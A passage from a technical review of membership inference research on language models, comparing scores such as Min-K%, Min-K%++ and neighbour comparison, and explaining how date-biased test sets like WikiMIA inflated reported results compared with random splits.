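All three AUCs fell as the dataset grew. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend in fine-tuned classifiers. The guesser's advantage at a fixed false-positive rate followed a power law, so each doubling of the examples per class reduced it by the same proportion.

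GPT-2's small size, however, probably did not help the guesser. Arkhmammadova and colleagues found that the AUC for plain loss on Wikipedia text rose from 0.74 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.985 for one with a billion. A larger model can learn more about each text in the same number of passes.

Detection also depends on the fine-tuning method. Mattern and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2, but many people now use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on XSum, their score detected 98.6% of members after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.7% after LoRA. Both runs used the same learning rate and number of epochs, so the LoRA model may simply have learned less from the data.

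## 2023–2024: Scores that work on dated test sets and fail on random splits

Pretrained models are harder to test than fine-tuned ones because their training data is larger and less often repeated, and they have no ready-made reference model. From late 2023, researchers tried to correct the loss using little more than the target model's own token probabilities, and by 2024 they were reporting AUCs above 0.8. But in most of those tests, the members were older texts than the non-members. When researchers drew both groups at random from one collection, the same scores mostly had AUCs below 0.6.

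### Min-K%: the least likely tokens

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the hypothesis that a text the model has not trained on tends to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a training text contains fewer. Their score, Min-K% Prob, averages the loss over only the least likely k% of the tokens:

Min-K%(x) = −(1/|S|) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}), summed over the tokens in S

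where S is the set of those tokens and |S| is their number. With k = 100 this is the ordinary loss. Shi and colleagues tried values from 10 to 50 on held-out data, settled on 20 and used it throughout. They also leave out the minus sign, so in their version a higher score suggests a member.

Suppose two texts of ten tokens both have an average loss of 2.2 nats. In the member, eight tokens have a loss of 2.0 nats and two have a loss of 3.0. In the non-member, eight have a loss of 1.25 and two have a loss of 6.0. With k = 20, the Min-K% score is 3.0 for the member and 6.0 for the non-member.

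There is some reason to expect this pattern, since training raises the scores of improbable tokens more than those of probable ones, which have less room to improve. But Min-K% is still a loss, measured on fewer tokens, and it includes no estimate of difficulty. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen texts made of common words for training data.

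### Min-K%++: each token against its alternatives

A probability of 0.2 can be high or low, depending on what else could have come next. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, whose first version appeared in April 2024, therefore standardise the loss at each position before averaging:

z_t = (ℓ_t − μ_t) / σ_t

Here ℓ_t is the loss on the actual token, −log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}). The expected loss μ_t is the mean of −log p over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability, and σ_t is the corresponding standard deviation. The Min-K%++ score is the average of z_t over the k% of tokens with the highest values. Zhang and colleagues again use the opposite sign.

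They illustrate the idea with a ten-token vocabulary and two positions where the actual token has probability 0.2. The other probabilities below are invented.

| Probabilities of the other nine tokens | Loss | Expected loss | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.089 each | 1.61 | 2.26 | 0.32 | −2.0 |
| 0.72 for one, 0.01 for each of the rest | 1.61 | 0.93 | 1.20 | +0.57 |

Plain loss and Min-K% give the two positions the same score. Min-K%++ counts the top row as evidence for membership, because the actual token was the most probable one at a position where the model spread its probability over many tokens. In the bottom row, the model gave a high probability to a different token.

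This method is close to neighbour comparison, since the same model scores the token and its alternatives. It needs no masked model and no extra runs of the target model, whereas the neighbour score took 25 times as much computation in Zhang and colleagues' tests. However, it does not account for how a different word would have affected the tokens that follow.

Their theoretical argument is also familiar: training places texts near local peaks of likelihood, at least if the data are continuous. To support it, they altered single pixels in an image-generating model's training images and found that this made the images less likely. But a single odd pixel may make almost any image less likely, including images the model never saw, which would weaken this evidence.

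The standardised score can also rise when it should fall. If the actual token has probability p and the other tokens share the rest equally, z is −√((1 − p)/p). This is −2.0 at p = 0.2 but only −0.1 at p = 0.99. A token that the model has learned almost perfectly can therefore look less like part of a training text than one it has barely learned. Averaging only the highest values limits the problem, because neither token is likely to be among them.

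### Other scores from the same period

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* introduces DC-PDD, which adjusts each token's probability for how common the token is in a large public collection of text. DC-PDD needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the text, while Min-K%++ needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which are rarely available for closed models.

ReCaLL puts texts known to be absent from the training data (non-members) in front of the text being tested and measures the relative change in its log-likelihood. This unrelated context should disturb the predictions more if the tested text is a member. CAMIA tracks how the loss changes from the beginning of a text to its end, because a repetitive text becomes easy to predict even without any memory of the training data.

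*Gap-K%* (2026) is a more recent score of this kind. It measures the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction, and smooths the result over a few neighbouring tokens.

### WikiMIA

To test Min-K%, Shi and colleagues used dates to find texts whose membership they knew. Their test set, WikiMIA, consists of Wikipedia pages about events. The 394 non-members are pages created after 1 January 2023, too late to be in the tested models' training data. The 394 members come from pages created before 2017, which were probably included because most developers train on a copy of Wikipedia. They cut the pages to 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens and also had ChatGPT paraphrase them.

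The left-hand results column shows their average AUC over five models and both versions of the texts. The other two columns show averages that Zhang and colleagues reported for a partly different set of five models, on the original texts only.

| Score | Shi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, 32 tokens | Zhang and colleagues, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.67 | 0.665 | 0.674 |
| Neighbour score | 0.65 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
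| Comparison with a smaller model | 0.66 | 0.632 | 0.667 |
| Min-K% | 0.72 | 0.678 | 0.710 |
| Min-K%++ | – | 0.783 | 0.772 |

The standardisation made a large difference on Meta's LLaMA models. For LLaMA-13B and texts of 32 tokens, the AUC was 0.680 with raw log-probabilities, 0.773 after subtracting the mean, 0.750 after dividing by the standard deviation alone and 0.848 after both. The gain was much smaller on Pythia-6.9B, where the AUC rose from 0.663 to 0.703. The gain also may not carry over to other tests. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compares the scores on original and paraphrased texts for five models with 2.7 to 20 billion parameters. On original texts of 32 tokens, Min-K%++ had an average AUC of 0.594, lower than Min-K% (0.623) and perplexity (0.622).

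Paraphrasing a text should weaken a score that detects what a model learned about the text's wording. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests on 32-token texts, the average AUC of the loss was 0.665 on the originals and 0.671 on the paraphrases, and that of Min-K%++ fell only from 0.783 to 0.759. A paraphrase keeps the events, names and dates, so much of what these scores detected must have been in the content.

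Shi and colleagues also used Min-K% to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They chose a threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. On these books, Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for loss and 0.75 for neighbour comparison. They then applied the threshold to excerpts from 100 books in Books3, a collection of copyrighted books. For nearly 90 of the books, it flagged more than half of the excerpts. GPT-3 may well have trained on them, but all 100 books were older than the 2023 books used to set the threshold, so a rule that only separated older books from newer ones would have flagged them too.

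### Pythia on a random split

Duan and colleagues avoided the difference in dates by using Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile's test set was chosen at random, so its texts differ from the training texts only by chance. The researchers took 10,000 texts from each set, cut the longer ones to their first 200 words, and tested models of several sizes that had been trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents.

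| Parameters | Loss | Neighbour score | Min-K% | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.506 | 0.511 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.508 | 0.521 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.530 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.549 |
| 12 billion | 0.513 | 0.511 | 0.521 | 0.558 |

The AUCs rise with model size but stay close to 0.5. With this many texts, a random score would typically land within about 0.004 of 0.5, so the AUC of 0.513 for loss on the largest model probably reflects a real effect, though one far too small to be useful. The earlier formula for the AUC of a loss threshold converts 0.513 to a membership effect of about 5% of the standard deviation of difficulty. If that standard deviation is half a nat, the effect is 0.023 nats per token, close to the average that Banaei and colleagues measured on OLMo 2.

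Subtracting the neighbours' loss did not help at any size. The reference score did best, but Duan and colleagues had tried eight reference models and kept the one that worked best, the 3-billion-parameter StableLM. On Wikipedia articles, the AUC for the largest Pythia model was 0.579 with StableLM and between 0.510 and 0.546 with the other seven. When they used StableLM as the reference for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, an earlier model in the OLMo series, the AUC on Wikipedia was 0.488.

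Zhang and colleagues reported that Min-K%++ did somewhat better on random splits. Its average AUC on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia was 0.561 across six sources in the Pile, excluding computer code, compared with 0.518 for loss and 0.580 for the reference score. Its advantage over loss was about a third as large as on WikiMIA. Zhang and colleagues' AUCs for loss are higher than Duan and colleagues', probably because they tested the Pythia models that were trained on the Pile with its duplicates.

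### The same model with later articles

Duan and colleagues then changed only the non-members. They kept Wikipedia articles from the Pile as members, which dated from before March 2020, but replaced the held-out articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model:

| Score | Random held-out articles | Later articles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
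| Neighbour score | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| zlib score | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Reference score | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model had not learned anything more about the members, so the increase must come from the later articles. They mention people, events and terms that were new or rare when Pythia was trained, which makes them harder to predict. The AUCs also generally rose on physics and mathematics papers from the preprint site arXiv as the non-members became more recent.

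The reference score rose the most, even though a reference model should cancel out differences in difficulty. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because StableLM, the reference model, was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, three years newer than the Pile's. Recent articles were therefore easier for StableLM than for Pythia, so subtracting StableLM's loss left them with high scores and made them look even less like members.

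A threshold set on recent texts can produce far more false positives when applied to older ones. A loss threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the later articles flagged 9.8% of the random held-out articles, none of which were in the training data. The corresponding figures were 10.3% for Min-K% and 7.5% for the reference score.

### Why pretraining leaves so little trace

Duan and colleagues offer several explanations for the results on random splits, including the size of the training data. To test this one, they used copies of the Pythia models saved about every 5,000 training steps until the end of the first pass. For each copy, they compared 1,000 members from the latest 100 steps with a fixed set of 1,000 non-members. The AUC began near 0.5, rose quickly over the first few thousand steps and then gradually fell. The members were always recent, so forgetting did not cause the fall.

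They attribute the fall to less overfitting as the amount of data grows relative to the size of the model. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, also usually falls during training, so a text seen late in training changes the model less even if the amount of earlier data makes no difference. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. One model, with 2.8 billion parameters, stayed near 0.5 throughout for no known reason.

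Another explanation is that the models make only about one pass over the data. Duan and colleagues tested 2.8-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on web text for one to 14 epochs. The AUC rose roughly in line with the number of epochs. Each model had processed 55 billion tokens in total, so the one trained for 14 epochs had seen only about four billion different tokens. The result therefore supports the two explanations together, but does not separate the effect of repetition from that of the smaller dataset.

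Duan and colleagues also point to phrases that members and non-members share. They found that, on average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in a non-member arXiv paper occur somewhere in the training data. The figure was 41% for biomedical papers and 77% for GitHub code. If most of a text's phrases occur in other documents, the model can learn them without that text, so whether that text was in the training data will make little difference.

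To test this, Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap. The AUCs rose sharply, but they acknowledge that this filter also selects unusual non-members. Meeus and colleagues measured this selection effect by training a classifier on the word counts of the members and the filtered non-members, without using any language model.

| Source | Loss, before filtering | Loss, after filtering | Word counts, after filtering |
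|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.580 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.574 | 0.539 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.730 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.860 |

On biomedical papers, word counts separated members from non-members as well as Pythia's loss did. The higher AUCs may therefore come largely from how the filter selected texts, so they are weak evidence that shared phrases had been hiding a membership effect. That explanation may still be right, but a proper test would need to select members and non-members by the same rule.

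The high AUC on GitHub before this filter probably has a similar cause. Duan and colleagues had already removed non-members that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. Because code is so repetitive, this left mainly unusual files. On the remaining files, word counts alone had an AUC of 0.679, almost the same as that of the loss. On an unfiltered random split of GitHub code, word counts had an AUC of 0.507.

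### Classifiers that never query the model

In June 2024, two groups independently showed how easy it was to solve the published test sets without a language model. Meeus and colleagues counted which words appeared in each text, trained a classifier on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) used similar classifiers and some even simpler rules on eight test sets, one of them made of captioned images.

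One rule for WikiMIA finds all the dates in a text and labels the text a member if the latest date is before 2023. It caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best published attack, Min-K%++, caught 43.2%. A classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%. In Meeus and colleagues' version of this classifier, the most useful words were mostly years, such as "2014" and "2023".

The table compares the AUCs of published attacks with those of methods that never query the model. The WikiMIA result obtained without querying the model is from Meeus and colleagues, and the others are from Das and colleagues.

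| Test set | Best published attack | Without a model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 128 tokens | 0.839 | 0.994 |
| Books, for GPT-3 | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers up to and after a cutoff | 0.678 | 0.723 |
| Duan and colleagues' later Wikipedia articles | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Duan and colleagues' later arXiv papers | 0.745 | 0.753 |

Unlike most of the attacks, the classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, so they would be of little use to someone trying to guess membership in practice. They are meant to show that the two groups differ. The date rule needs no labelled examples and still beat the best attack on WikiMIA.

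Members and non-members can differ in other ways even when their publication dates match. One test set used books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, that were all first published between 1850 and 1910. But the non-members were added to the library later, and Das and colleagues found that web links in the introductory text had changed from ".htm" to ".html" by then. Using such details in the first 1,000 characters, they identified 55.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best attack. When Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of every book, their classifier still had an AUC of 0.889, partly because of old-fashioned spellings such as "mediæval".

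### What the classifiers refute

These results show that a score can reach a high AUC on WikiMIA or a similar test set without detecting membership. They also undermine rankings of scores on such sets, because the highest-ranked score may just be the most sensitive to a text's date. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new methods that relied on such test sets.

A score could respond to both date and membership, so a classifier's success does not prove that an attack used the same clues or that it found no trace of training. Running the attacks on random splits gives better evidence. Meeus and colleagues tested 11 scores, including Min-K%++, on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and six sources from the Pile. All 66 AUCs were between 0.468 and 0.539. With only 500 members and 500 non-members per source, the test could not distinguish a very small effect from none, but it rules out anything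 close to the results on WikiMIA.

The random splits do not show that the scores could never work. Meeus and colleagues also tested them on CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.3 billion parameters, whose training data contained planted sequences of artificial text. Members and non-members came from the same generator, so they differed only by chance. The table gives AUCs for sequences of 100 tokens.

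| Score | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.509 | 0.538 | 0.592 |
| Neighbour score | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.566 |
| Min-K% | 0.509 | 0.547 | 0.626 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.599 |
| ReCaLL | 0.508 | 0.538 | 0.591 |
| Comparison with LLaMA-2 | 0.542 | 0.617 | 0.704 |

All six scores improved as the number of copies grew, so they do respond to training when its effect is large enough. The neighbour score was worse than plain loss in every column. LLaMA-2 had generated the planted sequences, so it may have measured their difficulty unusually well. Because the sequences were stranger than natural text, they were easier to memorise, and natural text with the same number of copies would probably be harder to detect.

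### Better tests

Both groups recommend random splits where they exist. The Pile's test set suits Pythia and other models trained on the Pile, but the Pile is too small to train the strongest current models. Das and colleagues also suggest using models trained on random parts of DataComp-LM, a much larger collection of web text. Developers usually filter their training texts for quality, so a tester would have to apply the same filter to the non-members.

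Meeus and colleagues add two other ways to randomise membership. Developers can plant unique sequences before training, as in CroissantLLM, though this measures something closer to the worst-case risk than the risk for ordinary text. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on a random part of a small dataset. This takes little compute and allows fair comparisons between scores, but it is unclear how far the results apply to pretraining.

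Most widely used models have no random split of members and non-members, so Meeus and colleagues propose taking members from just before the end of data collection and non-members from just after it. They tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, using arXiv papers from February and March 2023. Word counts separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.534, down from 0.690 for papers spread over many years, and the attacks on individual passages had AUCs between 0.497 and 0.516.

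Even texts written a month apart can differ. Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain the terms "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, and the computer vision conference ICCV, which the second term refers to, had its deadline that month. The method also requires knowing when data collection ended and having enough new texts from around that date. Enough texts are easier to find for arXiv papers, which appear in the thousands every month, than for crime novels, which are far fewer.

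Meeus and colleagues therefore advise reporting the results of a classifier that never queries the model alongside every attack. If this classifier does better than chance, the attack has to beat it. A chance-level result doesn't rule out differences between the two groups, because word counts can miss them. WikiMIA has remained in use despite these findings. *Gap-K%* reports results on both WikiMIA and Duan and colleagues' random splits.

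## 2024–2026: What makes a neighbour a fair comparison

Neighbour comparison beat plain loss in its first tests and mostly failed to do so in later ones. The reasons are easier to see if the earlier formula for the score is rewritten in three parts. Let m again be the membership effect on a text, and r the share of that effect that spreads to the text's neighbours. Let c be the edit cost, which is how much harder the neighbours would be than the original for a twin of the model that never trained on the text. Then

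neighbour score = −(1 − r)m − c

For a non-member, m is zero and the score is just −c.

### Spread and edit cost

Training on a text can also lower the loss on its neighbours, which weakens the membership signal. Let r be the neighbours' drop in loss as a fraction of the text's own drop. Subtracting the neighbours' loss leaves the whole membership effect when r is 0 and none of it when r is 1, where the score contains no information about membership.

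Edit cost does harm only if it varies from text to text. With τ as its standard deviation, the earlier formula for the AUC becomes

AUC = Φ((1 − r)m / (τ√2))

An edit that reduces spread often increases the variation in how much the edit itself changes the loss. The figures below are invented and assume a membership effect of 0.1 nats.

| Edit | Share that spreads (r) | Variation in edit cost (τ) | AUC |
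|---|---|---|---|
| Very slight | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Drastic | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

The slight edit has the least noise but leaves only a tenth of the signal, while the drastic edit keeps nearly all of it but adds too much noise.

A neighbour made by changing one word unavoidably shares some of the original text's membership effect. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so changing the tenth word of a sentence does not affect the probabilities of the first nine. Any membership effect on those nine words cancels when one text's loss is subtracted from the other's. If both the effect and the edits are spread evenly over the text, about half of the effect cancels this way. The words after the edit still have nearly the same context, so what the model learned from the original probably helps it predict them in the neighbour too.

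### Members with a few tokens changed

Duan and colleagues measured how changing a few tokens affects a member's score. They took Wikipedia articles and arXiv papers from the training data and replaced 1, 10 or 25 randomly chosen tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Separately, they used the neighbour method to replace a small share of the tokens, such as 5%, with similar ones. They then applied thresholds that wrongly flagged 1%, 5% or 10% of ordinary non-members as members, and counted how many edited members were still flagged.

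These are the results for similar tokens:

| Score and source | Edited members flagged at the 5% threshold | At the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, arXiv | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Loss, Wikipedia | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Reference score, arXiv | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Reference score, Wikipedia | 3.0% | 8.2% |

Replacing tokens with random ones lowered the shares further. After a single replacement, the reference score flagged at most 0.7% of the edited members at the 10% threshold, and the loss flagged none.

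The tests therefore classed almost all edited members as non-members, but they had also missed most unedited members. With an AUC of 0.516 for loss on Wikipedia, a threshold that flags 10% of non-members flags little more than 10% of members. Edited members were flagged less often than texts the model had never trained on, which is more informative than the high miss rate.

This supports neighbour comparison in one respect. The method uses neighbours as examples of text outside the training data, and a loss threshold also classifies them as non-members, even when they differ from a training text by only a few words.

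The neighbours look too much like non-members. A fair neighbour would have the loss that the original would have had if the model had not been trained on it. A threshold that flags 10% of non-members should then flag about 10% of the neighbours, but on Wikipedia it flagged about 2.4%. If losses are normally distributed, that drop corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.7 standard deviations, whereas an AUC of 0.516 implies a membership effect of only about 0.06 standard deviations. On these figures, the rise from editing is at least 12 times the membership effect, so even modest variation in the rise could hide the effect. Changing only one word should raise the loss much less, but subtracting the neighbours' loss would then also remove more of the membership effect.

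The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from losing the benefit of training, because Duan and colleagues edited only members. Making the same edits to non-members would have shown how much the edits alone raise the loss. The result for a single random token is also puzzling. One very unlikely token might add 15 nats to the total loss of a 200-word text, which is less than 0.1 nats per token. That seems too little to move every text above a threshold that normally flags 10% of non-members, and Duan and colleagues don't explain why it did.

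The reference score flagged more of the edited members than the loss did. For the random tokens, Duan and colleagues suggest that the edits also raise the reference model's loss, so subtracting that loss removes part of the increase. An increase that is equal in both models cancels out, which may also help explain why Fu and colleagues had success on fine-tuned models by comparing how sharply the loss rises around a text in two models.

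Duan and colleagues propose a version of the membership test in which any text close enough in meaning to a training text counts as a member. If a model was trained on "Product launch in Q2, 2025", someone worried about a leak would also care about "Q2 2025 release", which the usual definition counts as a non-member. Neighbour comparison would be badly suited to this version of the test, because it relies on a contrast between a training text and its neighbours, which would also count as members.

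### Near-copies in the training data

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much training on near-copies of a text helps a model learn the text itself. They used LLaMA-2 to generate 100 sequences of 100 tokens each. They inserted each sequence into a different public-domain book, along with nine near-copies in which a masked language model had replaced some of the tokens. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on the books for one epoch, then tested whether they could detect that it had trained on the original sequences. They scored each sequence by dividing CroissantLLM's loss on it by LLaMA-2's.

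| Text inserted in each book | AUC |
|---|---|
| The original once | 0.59 |
| The original and nine near-copies, 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original and nine near-copies, 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original ten times | 0.90 |

If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the effects of the copies add up, a near-copy with four replacements contributed about 85% as much as an exact copy, and one with 32 replacements contributed about 23% as much. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, an Imperial College London news release about the group's research, gives 60–80% for near-copies with 10% of the text changed.

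These figures also suggest how much of a membership effect spreads to neighbours. To first order, how much a training step on text x helps text y depends on the product of their gradients, which is the same in both directions. If training on a near-copy helps the original 85% as much as training on the original itself, then training on the original should help the near-copy by a similar amount. Subtracting the near-copy's loss would then leave only about 15% of the membership effect, or about 0.003 of the average 0.022 nats per token in the OLMo 2 experiment. This is an extrapolation from artificial sequences and one fine-tuned model, and nobody has checked it on ordinary pretraining text. Later experiments on OLMo 2 measured spread between separate documents on related subjects.

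Shilov and colleagues also found that near-copies reinforced memorisation of the original more when the masked model considered the replacement tokens likely. This is a problem for neighbour comparison, which uses a masked model so that the edits themselves raise the loss only slightly. The more natural the replacements, the more of the membership effect the neighbours are likely to share.

Neighbour comparison can go wrong when the training data contains a text's neighbours or a close variant of the text, and figures from the Pile suggest that this may not be rare. Among sequences that occur repeatedly in the Pile, almost 30% also have a near-copy with at most four tokens replaced, and 10% have as many near-copies as exact copies. Developers often remove exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, but this can miss near-copies with only a few scattered changes.

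### Noise instead of words

Replacing words gives little control over how far a neighbour is from the original text. *Noisy Neighbors* (Galli, Melis and Cucinotta, 2024) instead adds random Gaussian noise to the token embeddings and runs the rest of the model on the result. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of n dimensions, the expected distance from the original is about σ√n, so every neighbour is about equally far from its original text.

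The noise also suits the curvature argument better than word replacement does, because it consists of random steps in a continuous space that average to zero. But a noisy embedding usually corresponds to no actual word, so the model's response to it may have little to do with how predictable the text is.

Galli and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 60% of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used the other 40% for non-members. With ten noisy neighbours per text, they reached an AUC of 0.727. With ten reference models trained on parts of the same fine-tuning data, they reached 0.753, so noise did nearly as well without training any extra models. They did not compare noise with word replacement, and they reported difficulty reproducing some of the original neighbour results.

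As Galli and colleagues increased the noise, the AUC rose to a single peak and then fell. This may be because very slight noise leaves the neighbours with most of the membership effect, while very strong noise makes the loss erratic, but they did not measure either effect. They suggest finding the peak by binary search, which requires texts whose membership is already known. The method also requires access to the model's embedding layer. They present it as a tool that needs little compute, for developers auditing their own models, rather than as a realistic attack by an outsider.

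### Learning how much an edit should cost

Another approach is to predict an edit's effect on the loss from how much the edit changed the meaning. Mozaffari and Marathe (2024), in *Semantic Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Models*, make neighbours by hiding random words and having T5 fill the gaps. A separate embedding model converts the original and each neighbour into lists of 1,024 numbers that represent their meaning. The researchers subtract one list from the other and append the difference in the target model's loss. A small neural network, trained on texts with known membership, turns these 1,025 numbers into a probability of membership, and the final score is the average over all the neighbours.

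Changing "great" to "good" should raise the loss less than changing "great" to "green". A network that has learned the usual rise for each kind of change can detect when a rise is larger than expected. This would reduce τ in the three-part formula without changing the spread of the edits.

On Wikipedia articles and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the method had an AUC of 0.674, compared with 0.589 for the reference score, the next best. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 10.4% of members, compared with 6.7% for the reference score. This is a large gain for pretraining data. But unlike simpler scores, the method uses a network that must be trained on known members and non-members. The network's inputs also contain information about the texts themselves, because the way an embedding changes depends partly on the topic. Some of the method's success could therefore come from differences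 between the two groups of articles. Running the same network without the loss differences would show how much.

### Scrambling the text

By contrast, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024) use plainly unnatural neighbours in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs*. They make each one by swapping randomly chosen pairs of tokens. The number of swaps is 30% of the number of tokens, so a 100-token text undergoes 30 swaps and comes out badly scrambled. They use five neighbours per text.

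They also replace the average loss with what they call the polarised distance. This is the average log-probability of the 5% of tokens the model predicts best, minus the average for the 30% it predicts worst. Their final score compares this distance in the original text with the same distance in the scrambled copies.

The method had the highest average AUC on both test sets. On WikiMIA it averaged 0.657, compared with 0.629 for Min-K%, 0.613 for loss and 0.590 for the neighbour score. On a similar set of Stack Exchange posts, the averages were 0.621, 0.593, 0.587 and 0.554, in the same order. The gap in dates between members and non-members is about the same in the Stack Exchange set as in WikiMIA, so both results may reflect the age of the texts more than whether they were in the training data.

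Ye and colleagues also tested different neighbours on LLaMA-13B while keeping the polarised distance. Random swaps gave an AUC of 0.706 on WikiMIA. Using no neighbours lowered it by 4.2%, and using neighbours from a masked language model lowered it by 7.5%, so natural-looking neighbours were worse than none. The researchers believe swaps work better because scrambled text is more clearly a non-member. That would mean less spread, but they did not measure the spread.

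Scrambling worked badly with ordinary loss. Keeping the swaps but replacing the polarised distance with perplexity lowered the AUC by 17.4%, to about 0.58, whereas perplexity without any neighbours had reached 0.664. On the Stack Exchange posts, the same change lowered the AUC from 0.605 to about 0.50. Presumably the increase in loss from scrambling varies so much from text to text that it overwhelms everything else in the average. The worst-predicted tokens alone, with the same scrambled copies, did almost as well as the full method, so the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of neighbours.

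### Neighbours as one signal among many

*Semantically Aware Attacks on Text-based Models* (Glänte, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, added a neighbour score to CAMIA, which calculates 72 signals from the sequence of token losses and combines them into one decision. Glänte gave the neighbour score extra weight so that the other 72 signals would not outweigh it.

The thesis also tests whether the choice of word to replace matters. Glänte made one neighbour for each of the tokens with the highest loss, on the theory that these are the most informative about membership, rather than taking BERT's best replacements wherever they occurred. Other versions placed the edits near the point where the loss stops falling steeply, because a model may by then have begun to recognise a text it was trained on.

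On Pythia and GPT-Neo models and six sources from the Pile, these additions often raised the share of members caught at low false-positive rates but left the AUC about the same. The neighbour score may therefore help identify a few strongly memorised texts even though it does little for the rest. Some of the gains could be due to chance, however, because Glänte tried several weights, numbers of neighbours and ways of placing the edits, and reporting the best of many settings can produce small improvements by chance alone.

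### Neighbours in place of LiRA's reference models

Rita and colleagues use the offline LiRA formula without its reference models. They score many neighbours of the example with the target model, and use the mean and standard deviation of those scores in place of the ones from the reference models. Unlike the ordinary neighbour score, the result accounts for how much the neighbours' scores vary.

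Rita and colleagues tested this only on image classifiers, where it is easier to control how similar a neighbour is. They either searched the test set for the images most similar to the original or used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make variations of the original by adding noise and then removing it. A setting called strength determines how much a variation may differ from the original.

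A neighbour has to be close enough to the original to show how the model would score the original if it had not trained on it, but if it is too close, the model's memory of the original affects the neighbour's score too. In one example, image variations made at a strength of 0.45 scored like a training image, while those made at 0.75 scored much more like an image the model had not trained on.

The best distance between an image and its neighbours differs from image to image. If the model can hardly memorise an image, the image's score is much the same whether or not it was in the training data, so its neighbours can safely be close. Images that the model memorises easily need more distant neighbours. But to choose the right distance, the guesser would have to know how strongly the model memorised the image, which is close to what the test is supposed to find out. Rita and colleagues found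 no way to measure in advance how good a neighbour is, and call this an open problem.

Their partial solution is to score the neighbours with a copy of the model saved early in training, while still scoring the original image with the finished model. The early copy has learned what dogs and aeroplanes generally look like but has not yet memorised individual images, so even close neighbours are mostly free of contamination. This makes r small without more drastic edits. The early copy is also weaker, which can introduce errors if it lags behind the finished model more on some images than on others. Few outsiders can obtain such copies, but a developer auditing its own model can easily save them.

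The table compares the best version, which uses generated neighbours and an early copy, with an earlier method that doesn't correct for the difficulty of each image. It shows the share of members each method catches at a 0.1% false-positive rate. CINIC-10 is another collection of small photographs, and RelaxLoss is a defence against membership inference without a formal guarantee.

| Classifier | No correction | Neighbours | LiRA |
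|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with differential privacy | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

Comparison with neighbours recovered most of LiRA's advantage on the undefended CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 classifiers, but much less of it when a defence had weakened the signal. On CIFAR-100, no correction was needed, since 99.3% of members were caught without neighbours. Using similar images from the test set as neighbours, scored with the finished model, reduced that share to 74.9%. Scoring them with an early copy of the model raised it to 99.0%, which is good evidence that the finished model's scores for the neighbours were part of the problem.

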